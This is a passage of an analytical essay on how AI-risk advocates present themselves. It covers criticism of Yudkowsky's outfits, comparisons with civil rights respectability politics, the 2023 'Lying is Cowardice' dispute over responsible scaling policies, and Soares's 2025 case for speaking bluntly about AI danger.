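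It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the outfit. The clothes did become a topic in a follow-up show, Shapira's *Doom Debates!*, which has a segment of about six minutes titled "Why Yud Wore Steampunk." But a reader who had only listened to the audio still thought the debate had failed, and blamed the challenger in a comment on defenderofthebasic's post *yudkowsky is not a serious researcher*. By his own account, the challenger had arranged the payment in the hope of restricting what Yudkowsky could say about AI on grounds of commercial disparagement. The reader found him half-baked and under-researched, and thought Yudkowsky could have had a serious conversation in kaleidoscope glasses if his opponent had wanted one. This supports Kuperman's opening complaint, about taking the booking at all, and weakens the complaint about clothes. A commenter who otherwise defended Yudkowsky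 agreed that it is probably wise not to debate people who stay anonymous.

### 300 out of 571

Kuperman's one piece of data is a poll somebody ran on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of the podcaster Sam Harris, about whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously. Of 571 respondents, 300 (52.5 percent) said no.

The respondents chose to vote, and people with strong feelings about Yudkowsky probably voted more often than people without. If everyone who did not vote no is counted as taking him seriously, and people who dismiss him were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, then about 36 percent of the forum dismisses him. If they were half as likely to vote, the figure is about 69 percent. Even a perfectly random sample of 571 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, enough to leave open which side had the majority.

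The poll shows that several hundred followers of a podcast on which Yudkowsky had once been a guest did not think he deserved to be taken seriously, which is good reason for anyone who believed such people were rare to change their mind. It doesn't show why they voted as they did, and it can't measure the effect of a steampunk outfit in 2026, because it came before much of the press attention to his clothes. It also covered only Yudkowsky, so there is no comparison. If 60 percent of the same forum would have dismissed a professor who said the same things in a suit, the 52.5 percent who dismissed Yudkowsky would be a good result for him.

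A commenter said that having about 45 percent of voters take Yudkowsky seriously was a good achievement for such a surprising and alarming conclusion. Kuperman replied that the poll asked whether to take Yudkowsky seriously, not whether to agree with him. He gave the example of William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher whom he takes fairly seriously while rejecting his arguments for God. The distinction is fair, but Reddit voters may not have drawn it. Someone who finds the idea of extinction by AI ridiculous is likely to click "No" whoever is presenting it. Kuperman called the poll the best evidence on whether Yudkowsky persuades a general audience. The Existential Risk Observatory's small test of his TIME article was better evidence, though it could not measure the effect of his clothes because readers did not see them.

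The other evidence in the post is even weaker. Kuperman says major news outlets have focused on Yudkowsky's fashion sense, but cites only one article, which had a picture of Yudkowsky in a sparkly hat. The article was behind a paywall, and Kuperman had not read all of it.

### What readers objected to

Kuperman's readers mostly disliked the post and voted it down to −11 points. One said that telling people how to dress, whom to talk to or how to live always felt authoritarian. Kuperman answered that a private person's clothes would be nobody's business, but that people who want to influence a society do better if they follow its norms. This answer seems right, if incomplete. Kuperman had no power over Yudkowsky and was giving unwelcome advice, not orders, and the only penalty anyone in the thread imposed was the downvotes on Kuperman's post.

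A gentler critic granted that normal clothes would help a little, and would have insisted on them for a meeting with the president. But the critic argued that this was an unserious debate with 17,000 views, and that Yudkowsky, a tired man over forty who expects the world to end in his lifetime, should be allowed to wear goggles. Kuperman replied that the video will stay public, and that anyone who wants to call Yudkowsky an unqualified grifter can point to it later. Both are right, so how much the goggles matter depends on how often people will dig out the video. The low view count suggests they rarely will, which favours the critic's position.

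Another commenter suspected that polish now works against a speaker, because people are fed up with a professional elite trained to sell nonsense convincingly. A guest who seems a bit casual may therefore do no harm. The commenter called this an empirical question and admitted to having no proof. A defender of the 2023 podcasts had said something similar about Yudkowsky seeming genuine. Kuperman, who is from Florida, answered that people there wouldn't mind casual clothes but would find this outfit distracting, because it was "both ostentatious and absurd". That is a good reply, because distrust of slick people is a reason to dress casually, and a costume can look as calculated as a suit.

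Some anecdotal evidence also suggests that appeals to authority still work. defenderofthebasic thought that the physicist Sean Carroll relied on his standing instead of explaining the science in a televised debate in May 2025. The writer considered this a poor way to argue, but found that people on Twitter and Reddit overwhelmingly sympathised with Carroll.

The most interesting objection came from a commenter with "no love for Yudkowsky", who drew on the example of the free software movement, which holds that people should be free to study, change and share the programs they use. Its presentable intellectuals and its famously eccentric founder, Richard Stallman, made public appearances at the same time. The commenter thought that men in business suits would win over the people who listen to men in business suits, and that an odd speaker could reach everyone else. Yudkowsky is very good at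 reaching such outliers, and those he has gathered have been unusually effective at spreading his ideas.

Kuperman asked whether the movement really needed to make a special effort to attract "steam punk enthusiasts". This misses the point, which was about unusual people in general, and LessWrong is fair evidence that Yudkowsky attracts them. A better answer is that the job has changed from starting a research field to passing a treaty, and a few hundred brilliant oddballs can only do the first.

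The history of free software doesn't perfectly support either side. In 1998 some of its programmers began to promote the same kind of software under a new name, "open source", because they thought the old talk of freedom sounded moralising and put businesses off. This worked without anyone silencing Stallman, who went on giving speeches while companies took up open source on an enormous scale. But he complained that the new name left out users' freedom, which was the reason for the movement, and many people who now write open source software have never given that much thought. The respectable wing succeeded by promoting a milder message, and AI risk campaigners who want a worldwide ban should worry about that more than about what anybody wears.

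The critic who had defended the goggles also said they opposed a norm about clothing for the same reason they would oppose one requiring a gay person to hide their sexuality for public approval. Kuperman laughed at the comparison. Yudkowsky has worn normal clothes before, and a taste in clothes is not nearly as deep or fixed as a sexual orientation.

Kuperman is right about this case, but whether a trait can be changed can't be the whole test. People can change their religion, but most would still object if a movement told a Sikh spokesman to take off his turban. Kenji Yoshino, a legal scholar, argues in *Covering* (2006) that a demand to tone down a disfavoured identity can do real harm even when the person can comply. American courts have often been less sympathetic. In 1981 Renee Rogers, a black employee of American Airlines, challenged a rule against braided hairstyles and lost, partly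 because the judge reasoned that a hairstyle, unlike race, is easy to change. That does not show that the airline was entitled to ask her to change it. The more important questions are how much the person loses by complying and whether the norm expresses contempt for a group. Yudkowsky would lose little by giving up a hat he likes, and a norm against it would express little, if any, contempt for a group.

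### Respectability in the civil rights movement

Other people have faced this kind of choice with much higher stakes. Between 1880 and 1920, women in the black Baptist church taught temperance, thrift, cleanliness, sexual restraint and good manners, and treated each person's public conduct as a concern for the whole race. The historian Evelyn Brooks Higginbotham gave this strategy its usual name, the "politics of respectability", in her study of these women, *Righteous Discontent* (1993).

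Higginbotham saw this as more than deference. White Americans routinely described black women as immoral and used this to justify how they treated them. A woman who insisted on her respectability was contradicting them and claiming equal dignity, and many of the women who preached good manners also protested against segregation and lynching. But Higginbotham also recognised that the strategy accepted much of the white middle class's idea of proper behaviour, and that it led better-off black women to scold poorer ones, as if people who were loud on the street were partly to blame for discrimination.

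Later critics, including the political scientists Cathy Cohen and Fredrick Harris, focused on those costs. Cohen's *The Boundaries of Blackness* (1999) describes how black leaders and organisations were slow to take up the issue of AIDS in the 1980s, when many of the people dying were gay men and drug users whom the leaders did not want representing the community. She calls this secondary marginalization, in which the more accepted members of a rejected group police the rest. Harris argues in *The Rise of Respectability Politics* (2014) that telling people to correct their own behaviour distracts from changing the conditions they live in.

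The best-known case on the other side is from Montgomery, Alabama, where police arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin on 2 March 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Local black leaders considered building a campaign around her but decided against it. She was young, came from a poor neighbourhood, and struck some of them as too emotional. On appeal, a judge also dropped the segregation charge and upheld only the one for assaulting an officer, which made her case much less useful for challenging the law. People often give her pregnancy that summer as the reason for the decision, but the leaders had doubts before then.

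Nine months after Colvin's arrest, police arrested Rosa Parks. She was 42, a seamstress and the secretary of the local NAACP branch, and nobody could find much to say against her. The boycott that followed lasted 381 days. Colvin later said Parks had the right hair and look, and the kind of skin that people associated with the middle class.

Randall Kennedy, a law professor at Harvard, defends choices of this sort in *Lifting as We Climb*, a 2015 essay in Harper's Magazine. He argues that any group that depends on other people's opinion should pay attention to how it looks to them. Respectability is a public relations tactic, and its value depends on its purpose and how people practise it. Someone can advise a young black man to dress carefully for court without believing that his clothes would excuse a judge's bias. Kennedy thinks the critics have confused giving such advice with excusing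 the bias.

The Montgomery case supports his view, with one large qualification. Parks was the face of the boycott, but it was Colvin who was a plaintiff in *Browder v. Gayle*, the federal lawsuit that ended segregation on the city's buses. Colvin testified in May 1956, a couple of months after having her baby, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling that November. The leaders who had thought her unsuitable to rally a city still needed her as a witness. They chose a speaker to suit the audience without asking the other to leave the movement.

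Bayard Rustin's story is closer to the analogy that Kuperman laughed at. Rustin was the best organiser in the civil rights movement and was gay, and in 1963 its leaders would not let him direct the March on Washington under his own name. A. Philip Randolph, a trade unionist, took the title and made Rustin his deputy. Weeks before the march, Senator Strom Thurmond denounced Rustin in the Senate. Randolph publicly stood by him, the other leaders also supported him, and the march went ahead. Withholding the title from Rustin had not stopped an opponent from using him to attack the march, and the attack did little damage once his allies refused to join in.

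### How far the comparison goes

Most of the moral objection to Kuperman's request falls away because Yudkowsky chooses his hats, whereas Colvin did not choose her race, her age or her parents' income. Respectability politics is so bitter because it asks people to earn, by good behaviour, treatment that others already owe them. Nobody owes Yudkowsky belief, and nobody will deny him basic rights because of his goggles, so he would lose only a bit of fun by agreeing to the request.

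The difference also makes the request more likely to work. However well a black Baptist woman dressed in 1900, white people still held her race against her, which limited what good manners could get her. Yudkowsky can simply take off the hat. It is less clear how much he would gain, because listeners have a bigger reason to doubt him, which is that he says AI will kill everyone, and he would still be saying that however he dressed.

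Credentials are harder to classify. Yudkowsky once chose not to go to school, but a man in his mid-forties can't quickly get a doctorate, so in practice this demand is more like the doubts about Colvin than the ones about a hat. He can meet it only by giving up his role as a spokesperson. But credentials carry information in a way that hats and hair do not, and Colvin's pregnancy had no bearing on whether segregation was wrong. A listener who can't follow an argument about machine learning has some reason to prefer a speaker whom other experts have examined. That is a reason to have Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio address that listener, but it doesn't show that the listener is better off if Yudkowsky stops speaking publicly.

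Montgomery's leaders also had advantages that AI risk campaigners lack. Their organisations had the standing to pick a test case. They could also wait, because the buses would still be segregated in December, whereas many AI risk campaigners don't believe they have that much time.

Kuperman quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if dressing conventionally ever started to look like the difference between life and death, perhaps he would do it, "or more likely simply withdraw from public view". Yudkowsky is saying that he doubts his clothes matter much, and that if he came to think they did, he would sooner leave than conform. He doesn't say, as Kuperman infers, that he thinks humanity is doomed and so has stopped caring about his reputation. His withdrawal would suit Kuperman, who asked him to leave, but critics who only want him in a plain shirt have more to lose by pressing the point, because if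 they convinced him that his clothes mattered that much, he would probably stop giving interviews.

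## The 2023 dispute over "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* on LessWrong on 24 October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The two had founded Conjecture, a London alignment company, with Sid Black in 2021. They criticized people who, in their view, were saying too little about AI risk, whereas Yudkowsky's critics that spring had wanted him to say less or to say it better.

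The immediate cause of the dispute was a proposal for "responsible scaling policies", which a group of AI evaluators had published in September. The group, now called METR, was then part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Scaling means building ever larger and more capable models. Under such a policy, a company says what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR expected wide adoption to reduce the risk of catastrophe a good deal, but also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Christiano had advised on the idea, according to *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), and Anthropic had already adopted such a policy. Leahy and Alfour thought it gave companies a respectable way to keep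 scaling.

### The argument

Leahy and Alfour said they had heard the same reasoning from far too many people in the movement. According to this reasoning, stopping progress towards AGI would be great but is infeasible, so it is better to push for something feasible. Anyone who admits to an extreme belief or backs a hopeless policy will lose the credibility needed to do that, so people should be tactical about what they say while avoiding outright falsehoods.

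"Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" replied on moral grounds that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads other people to believe something false is lying, whatever you intend and however it feels. It also argued that hiding beliefs is bad strategy. It told readers "YOU ARE the Overton window," because the window depends on what people are willing to say, and someone who keeps quiet to stay inside it helps hold it in place.

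Silence also makes things harder for people who do call for a halt. Leahy and Alfour said that people kept telling them they were a minority voice and that most of the movement thought there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. They complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that ARC had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". They said they had seen very few people consistently call for a stop in public, and named Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the clearest examples.

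Leahy and Alfour instead wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. Safety staff at the companies would repeat this, then any company heads who agreed, and the movement could openly coordinate on a plan. Leahy and Alfour admitted that honest speakers would suffer for it at first. This part of the essay doesn't depend on calling anybody a liar. Someone could think that withholding an opinion is honest and still accept that nobody can organise around an opinion everyone withholds.

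### The chilling effect in numbers

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 50, 50, 80 and 90 percent, and the public takes the average of the estimates it hears.

| Who speaks | Mean estimate | Speakers above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 34 | 6 of 10 |
| All but the four highest | about 12 | 2 of 6 |
| All but the six highest | 7.5 | 0 of 4 |
| The six lowest, plus the one at 90 | about 23 | 3 of 7 |

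When the four most worried researchers keep quiet, the mean estimate falls from 34 percent to about 12 percent, even though nobody has said anything false. Most of the ten are above the 10 percent threshold Leahy and Alfour used, but most of the six still speaking are not. A politician who asked around would honestly report that only a minority were alarmed.

The two researchers at 20 percent, who used to be in the middle of the group, are now the most alarmed people still speaking. If being the most alarmed is what frightens people into silence, they may stop speaking too, which would leave a mean of 7.5 percent and no speaker above 10 percent.

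Reversing this is hard because someone has to go first. If only the researcher at 90 speaks up, the mean rises to about 23, but the next highest estimate is 20, so the speaker looks like a crank. If all four speak on the same day, the two at 50 look fairly ordinary, so each of the four has a reason to wait for the others. Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user who liked most of the essay's content but not its framing, made this point in the comments. He thought that saying the risk was above 10 percent would sound much less weird coming from fifty people at well-known institutions than from Yudkowsky alone.

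The example leaves out a lot. Newspapers don't print average estimates, and in 2023 they were often more interested in someone at 90 than someone at 5. People also stay silent because they are busy or unsure. And an estimate of the danger doesn't settle what to do about it, so a researcher at 50 may still oppose a halt. Most of the replies to Leahy and Alfour were about this last point.

### What the moderates said they believed

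The essay called Christiano "the loudest silence". He replied in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of going more slowly. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later, but usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult, so it would probably need clearer evidence of danger.

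The record supports him. In February, Christiano had given a workshop talk on how AI might seize control, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), and he had since cited a 50 percent figure for doom on a podcast. On the day the essay came out, he also published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), which he had written the week before because several people had asked him to. In it he wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, and that a durable global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies. But he thought the current risk was low enough that a company with a good plan could defensibly carry on. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chips would pile up in the meantime and some of the work would move to laxer countries. He also thought people could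 reasonably object to the word "responsible", since a policy that cut the risk tenfold might still leave a 1 percent chance of extinction.

Leahy and Alfour had written that anyone who thought a saner world would stop could easily prove them wrong by saying so. Christiano, the only person they had singled out for staying silent, had more or less said so in a post, though one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in their defence that they couldn't have known about it.

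Three days later Holden Karnofsky (2023), who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if people built AI soon on the current path. He worried about a partial pause. If governments banned large training runs but let algorithms and chips keep improving, progress after the ban could be extraordinarily fast.

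Karnofsky said he wrote because he feared that people could mistake his lack of active advocacy for opposition to things he supported. He thereby conceded much of what Leahy and Alfour had said about silence, but not that anyone had lied. One commenter told him that he and Open Philanthropy had been surprisingly quiet since GPT-4. Still, both men said that people had asked them to make their views clear, so it would be generous to credit the accusation of cowardice with prompting them to write.

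Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the essay "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial" and thought it misstated what people believed. The essay claimed that many in the movement privately thought all progress should already have stopped, and that there was otherwise more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die. Greenblatt answered that many of them thought policies short of a pause could get the risk below 10 percent. He thought that good scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring it below 5 percent. Another commenter, Joe Collman, was less confident of that but agreed that the essay was unclear, since few people would give the same probability for "if we don't stop today" and "if we never stop under any circumstances".

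Greenblatt also thought it was technically difficult to work out which kind of pause would be better than a good scaling policy, and that this made it hard to say anything brief about pausing. Halting the largest training runs might achieve little if hardware kept improving. He wrote under Karnofsky's post that halting hardware progress as well would probably mean dismantling companies like Nvidia, which he didn't expect the public to support. Someone who has never said "we should pause" may therefore be unsure of the details rather than hiding anything. Greenblatt said that if he were running the United States without strong international coordination, he would slow scaling considerably but mostly bring in safety standards. Someone replied that running the United States would put him in a great position to seek that coordination.

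Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, most clearly separated the belief that AI could be catastrophic from the belief that governments should impose a pause. He wanted people to state the first publicly but not the second, because he didn't think a generic pause would be good policy. He argued that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that warming was real, but that pressing them to endorse lower consumption had hurt it. He also said he would absolutely press a magic button that would stop all AGI progress for fifty years. This is consistent with his opposition to a pause, since no government has the power to do what the button would do. But a politician who had heard only that he opposed a pause would have a poor idea of how worried he was.

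A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a more everyday comparison. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and is not being dishonest unless they deny wanting $20. This seems to show that backing a second-best policy is not deceitful in itself, but it doesn't cover someone who avoids ever mentioning the $20.

### When leaving something out is a lie

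Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that the essay's definition of lying would cover his not mentioning that he takes an iron supplement once a week. People predictably and wrongly assume that he doesn't take one, so by that definition he has lied to nearly everyone he has met. He referred to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of the expectations that speakers and listeners rely on in conversation, and argued that an omission misleads in the bad way only when the listener could reasonably have expected to hear the missing fact. Filan wasn't sure when someone who wished AI companies would stop would have a duty to say so, and suggested that perhaps only big names would.

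Alfour answered such complaints in a follow-up, "On Lies and Liars". He defines a lie as anything that communicates "anti-information", which is information that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. This includes omission and misdirection, and people can do it by accident. He considers some lies justified, such as lying to a murderer at the door who asks where your friend is, or lying to protect one's private life. He calls someone a "liar" if they currently have a predictable pattern of lying, such as a colleague who misses five deadlines in a row and swears each time that they will meet the next one.

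He even thinks that a person can be as honest as they know how to be and still lie consistently. Newcomers bring reasonable doubts to a group that has heard them so often that it has polished answers ready. The newcomers find the answers convincing and repeat them in good faith. This is a shrewd description of how groups stop listening. But if a sincere person can be a liar, the word "liar" no longer carries the accusation that gave the original essay its force, because it makes no sense to call someone a coward for being sincerely mistaken.

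Collman objected most to the phrase "lying for personal gain", which the essay applied to people who conceal beliefs to gain influence, because most readers would take it to mean money or status. If the accused wanted influence in order to prevent extinction, the phrase would predictably give readers a false belief and so fail the essay's own test. Alfour replied that he could have been clearer, and that he had meant to distinguish actions that help everyone, such as raising standards of argument, from ones that help the person acting. A commenter on the follow-up asked Alfour for his five most controversial political opinions, on the grounds that withholding them would be a lie.

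Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the best example of harmful omission. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, Senator Gary Peters mentioned catastrophic projections about artificial general intelligence and asked how great the risk was and how soon it might matter. Two witnesses largely dismissed the idea. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, first said "I don't know" and then discussed audits and the supply of chips. Habryka thought this couldn't accurately summarise what Matheny believed.

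One commenter argued that the question had been about timing, but mostly changed their mind after someone went through the exchange in more detail. Ben Pace, also of LessWrong, judged that Matheny had avoided the question, and called this hiding rather than lying. That is probably fair. But this is a much better example than Christiano, because a senator had asked and had a right to expect an answer. Its weakness is that Habryka was guessing at Matheny's beliefs, and "I don't know" is a true answer from someone who is unsure. Tyre suggested Matheny could have said that he didn't know how likely catastrophe was but that, after following the subject for years, he found the concern credible.

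### The truck in Parliament Square

During this argument, ControlAI, then a new and anonymous campaign against responsible scaling policies, had a rented truck driving around Parliament Square in London with a video screen on its side. The video introduced Christiano as a government adviser who had "Made ChatGPT Possible", a reference to his work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. It showed him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent and the overall chance of doom at 50 percent. It also showed Sam Altman saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck carried the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control".

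Nobody disputed the quotations, and both were public. Warner (2023) used Altman's remark, and an interviewer's question about Christiano's 50 percent figure, in a lecture at Gresham College in London a few weeks later. Some commenters found the campaign's video unobjectionable. One called it decent advocacy but regretted that viewers might think the people pictured agreed with the rest of the campaign. That was a serious risk, because Christiano supported the policies that the slogan attacked.

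Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC and declared this as a conflict of interest, thought it 85 percent likely that the video was at least partly an attack on his boss. Even if it wasn't, he said, ControlAI should have asked for Christiano's consent. He also wanted Leahy and Alfour to say whether they had any connection with ControlAI, and thought it 97 percent likely that at least one of them did. He argued that people who want to change policy should be identifiable, especially if they attack those who disagree with them. A critic replied that this would rule out much legitimate anonymous speech, and that readers could understand the essay without knowing who paid for a truck. Neyman agreed that nobody should reveal the campaigners' identities against their will.

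By then ControlAI's website had started naming Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Neyman later added that a Guardian article had confirmed Leahy's involvement. That article, *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023), reports Leahy's warning that technology companies were trying to "capture" the summit. ControlAI now lists its staff by name. The request for names was reasonable, particularly in a dispute about candour. Readers of an essay demanding that people state their beliefs openly would have liked to know that its authors had ties to an anonymous campaign on the same subject.

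Neyman also objected to the essay's accusations of bad faith. He thinks it very important not to make such accusations without really strong evidence, because they make discussion almost impossible. If readers assume that everything a person says is calculated, nothing that person says can count in their favour, including Christiano's statement that he had never hidden his views. The drawback of this norm is that it protects people who really are hiding something, since strong evidence of private beliefs is seldom public. Leahy and Alfour's evidence was mostly private conversations with people they didn't name, which readers couldn't check.

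### Policing the cautious

The essay attacked people for speaking too cautiously, but pressing them to change their claims was policing too. In the follow-up, Alfour says that liars should face some consequences, short of insults or exclusion. The researchers in the example who sincerely put the risk at 5 or 10 percent may keep quiet if they expect allies to call them cowards who are shielding the AI companies. If all four keep quiet, the mean of the other six estimates is about 52 percent, and the public overestimates the researchers' concern instead of underestimating it.

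One defender preferred to call it accountability and thought that leaders should feel some pressure to state their true beliefs. The argument has some merit. Unlike giving in to a demand for silence, which leaves the public knowing less, giving in to a demand for candour leaves it knowing more, but only if the person making the demand will accept whatever answer comes back. Leahy and Alfour had largely decided what the answer was, and took other answers as signs of politicking.

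"Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" also drew criticism for its rhetoric, including in the most upvoted comment on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader complained that the community habitually picks at the style of unpopular arguments to avoid dealing with the substance. The commenter replied that loaded definitions are more than a matter of style because they make it harder to find the truth. Habryka let the essay stand on LessWrong although he disliked its tone. He explains in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation* (habryka and Alfour) that he gives people a lot of leeway when the choice is between saying something clumsily and not saying it at all.

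The same conversation covers Alfour's request, about a year earlier, that LessWrong delete comments criticising OpenAI under an OpenAI employee's post. One comment rewrote the post as if it came from the tobacco company Philip Morris. Habryka recalled Conjecture arguing that such comments would antagonise people at the labs and disrupt its behind-the-scenes diplomacy, which is the kind of reasoning the essay condemned. Alfour recalled that he had mostly wanted the insults removed, because a forum that invites guests should warn them what to expect. Hypocrisy wouldn't make the essay wrong, but the episode suggests that such tactical reasoning feels natural to the people doing the negotiating.

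Andrew Critch, a long-time AI safety researcher, had described a related danger five months earlier. His *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI was attracting too much criticism because its widely available products and many public statements made it easy to criticise. If the most forthright company suffers most, others learn to be less forthright, and the world hears less about the dangers of AI. Critch called this "shooting the messenger". He also regretted not having spoken up when AI safety advocates were rude to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, whose public views on the subject he thought had since become much worse.

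Critch objected to criticizing companies according to how much they disclose rather than how much harm they do, because this penalizes disclosure. He was not asking for leniency toward companies in general. In the same post, he says that regulators should probably ban Microsoft from training large models.

The truck fits his warning better than the essay does. Christiano had given a frank and alarming number on a podcast. A few months later, a campaign drove a truck around Parliament Square displaying that number above a slogan against his own policy, while two of the campaign's allies accused him of silence. The display and the accusation don't strictly contradict each other, since he had been frank about the risk and they wanted him to endorse a halt. But another researcher who put the risk at 50 percent could easily conclude that it was safest not to give a number.

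A commenter made a similar case for the heads of AI companies, telling Leahy that their public admissions of risk had been "absolutely massive" for its credibility and that he regularly quoted them himself. The commenter argued that if Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, their bosses would have been calling the risk science fiction. The May 2023 statement on extinction, which the company heads signed, is decent evidence that such admissions add credibility. *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence* (2023) notes that when a reporter next raised the question at the White House, "no one laughed". Another commenter disputed the comparison, arguing that without the safety-minded labs the race might have been slower and credible warnings less urgent. Either way, a movement that wants more company heads to admit the danger shouldn't make those who have done so regret it.

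### Who was telling people to keep quiet

Better evidence for a chilling effect came from people who disliked the essay's framing. Tyre had recently talked to a number of people in AI policy while helping to assess grants. He thought many of them argued for rules on advanced AI by citing bioweapons, a danger they believed in, though they worried more about an AI takeover. He didn't consider this a lie, provided they would answer a direct question truthfully. It bothered him more that they pressed others to do the same. Almost all of them were uneasy about newcomers "poisoning the well".

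As Tyre explains it, some enthusiastic beginners get a meeting with congressional staff, show that they don't know how Congress works, and propose a licensing scheme. The staff are polite but laugh about it afterwards. Six months later, an established group proposes something similar and finds that people already associate the idea with fools. Tyre thinks this really happens, so he doesn't see the policy people's caution as mere timidity. But he also suspects that they were keeping the Overton window from moving by all staying within it. Not everyone he spoke to agreed with the caution. One person wanted a new advocacy group to avoid matching its message to that of the person's own organisation.

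Habryka said much the same in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a written dialogue with Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and then moved to Washington. He said that for about five years, governance people had usually been the loudest in urging others to talk less about existential risk in public. Another commenter on the essay recalled that on the eve of the six-month pause letter's release, a senior figure in AI governance called it stupid because it would make later policy work much harder. Phillips (2023), who is outside the movement, writes in *Mind games* that when he was an adviser in Downing Street, researchers at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public.

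Most of this is anecdotal, and some of it is second-hand. It is still more convincing than the essay, because Tyre and Jimenez had no wish to help Conjecture. Jimenez left with doubts about the company's integrity and thought that it too knowingly misled people by leaving things out. She nevertheless agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for others. The evidence therefore still supports the claim that insiders discouraged talk of extinction, and that this left officials with a milder picture of the risk than many experts held. It doesn't show that those insiders were liars, or that most of them secretly wanted to stop AI at once.

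Habryka and Jimenez disagreed about whether the silence had been a mistake. Habryka thought people began ignoring the cautious advice after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, and that the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the statement on extinction finally moved policy. He suspected people could have spoken out like this at least a year earlier. Jimenez wasn't convinced that anyone could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared.

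ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the autumn of 2023 as a success. It reports that the prime minister declined to use the term "responsible scaling" when asked, and that the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies. It is unclear whether the campaign influenced either outcome. ControlAI later took its blunt message directly to lawmakers. The suspicion of scaling policies has held up better than the attack on Christiano's honesty. In a 2025 thread on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, after Anthropic had revised its policy, one participant complained that a company could rewrite such a policy whenever it was about to constrain the company. Another mostly agreed that it was "toothless", but added that Anthropic's employees didn't regard it as public relations.

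Jimenez also noticed a kind of omission that people arguing about lying had mostly overlooked. People in AI governance would say that AI had immense potential and risks, and that governments should balance innovation with safety. They might believe every word, but they didn't sound like people who thought everyone might die. She suspected that officials who heard this would mention catastrophic risk in a press release without taking a 10 percent chance of it seriously. She didn't think a grave tone was always right, since it can also lead listeners to ridicule the speaker. Tyre advised anyone in that position to prepare an answer that was true and whose consequences they could accept.

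## Nate Soares's case for blunt speech: a California bill and a 2025 book

In the summer of 2025, a couple of months before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares asked people who worry about AI to state their beliefs "loudly and often". His essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) shares Leahy and Alfour's complaint from two years earlier that people in AI policy hide their real fears. But Soares called such people cowardly without using the word "liar", and he focused mostly on what works.

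Soares thinks listeners pick up on how a speaker feels about a belief. If you seem ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone, people will treat the idea as shameful, and if you treat it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously. He also thinks speakers forget how much support they have. Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers have all said that the danger is real, so nobody has to talk as if it were a fringe concern. One reader replied that officials hear contradictory claims about AI all the time. Citing famous people can help start a conversation, but the speaker still has to explain the argument.

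Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including AI that repeatedly improves itself and a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

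The guests had clearly misjudged this official. It is harder to say how many officials are like that, since one who has dinner with the president of MIRI is probably more worried than most. Soares reports that people also tell him politicians just say what their supporters want to hear. His theory is also hard to refute. He says blunt talk is not a fair test if the speaker signals that the idea is weird. That is reasonable, but it lets someone blame the delivery whenever a blunt pitch fails.

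### Testing a sentence for courage

In the comments, Soares gave examples of courageous speech. A speaker might say that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity shouldn't be running it, or "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." His test is whether speakers have "straightforwardly named the key issue" and said how dire they think it is, which doesn't require them to be as alarming as possible.

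Soares attaches a condition about the speaker's beliefs to each of his examples of cowardly speech. The table shows how the test applies to three of his sentences, and to two of those sentences when speakers with different beliefs say them.

| What the speaker says | What the speaker believes | Courageous? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should be racing to superintelligence, but I'm trying because I'd do it better than the next guy | Exactly that | Yes |
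| It would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons | Superintelligence is the pressing danger | No |
| It would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons | Bioweapons are the pressing danger | Yes |
| Even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention | The chance is substantial | No |
| Even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention | The chance is very small | Yes |

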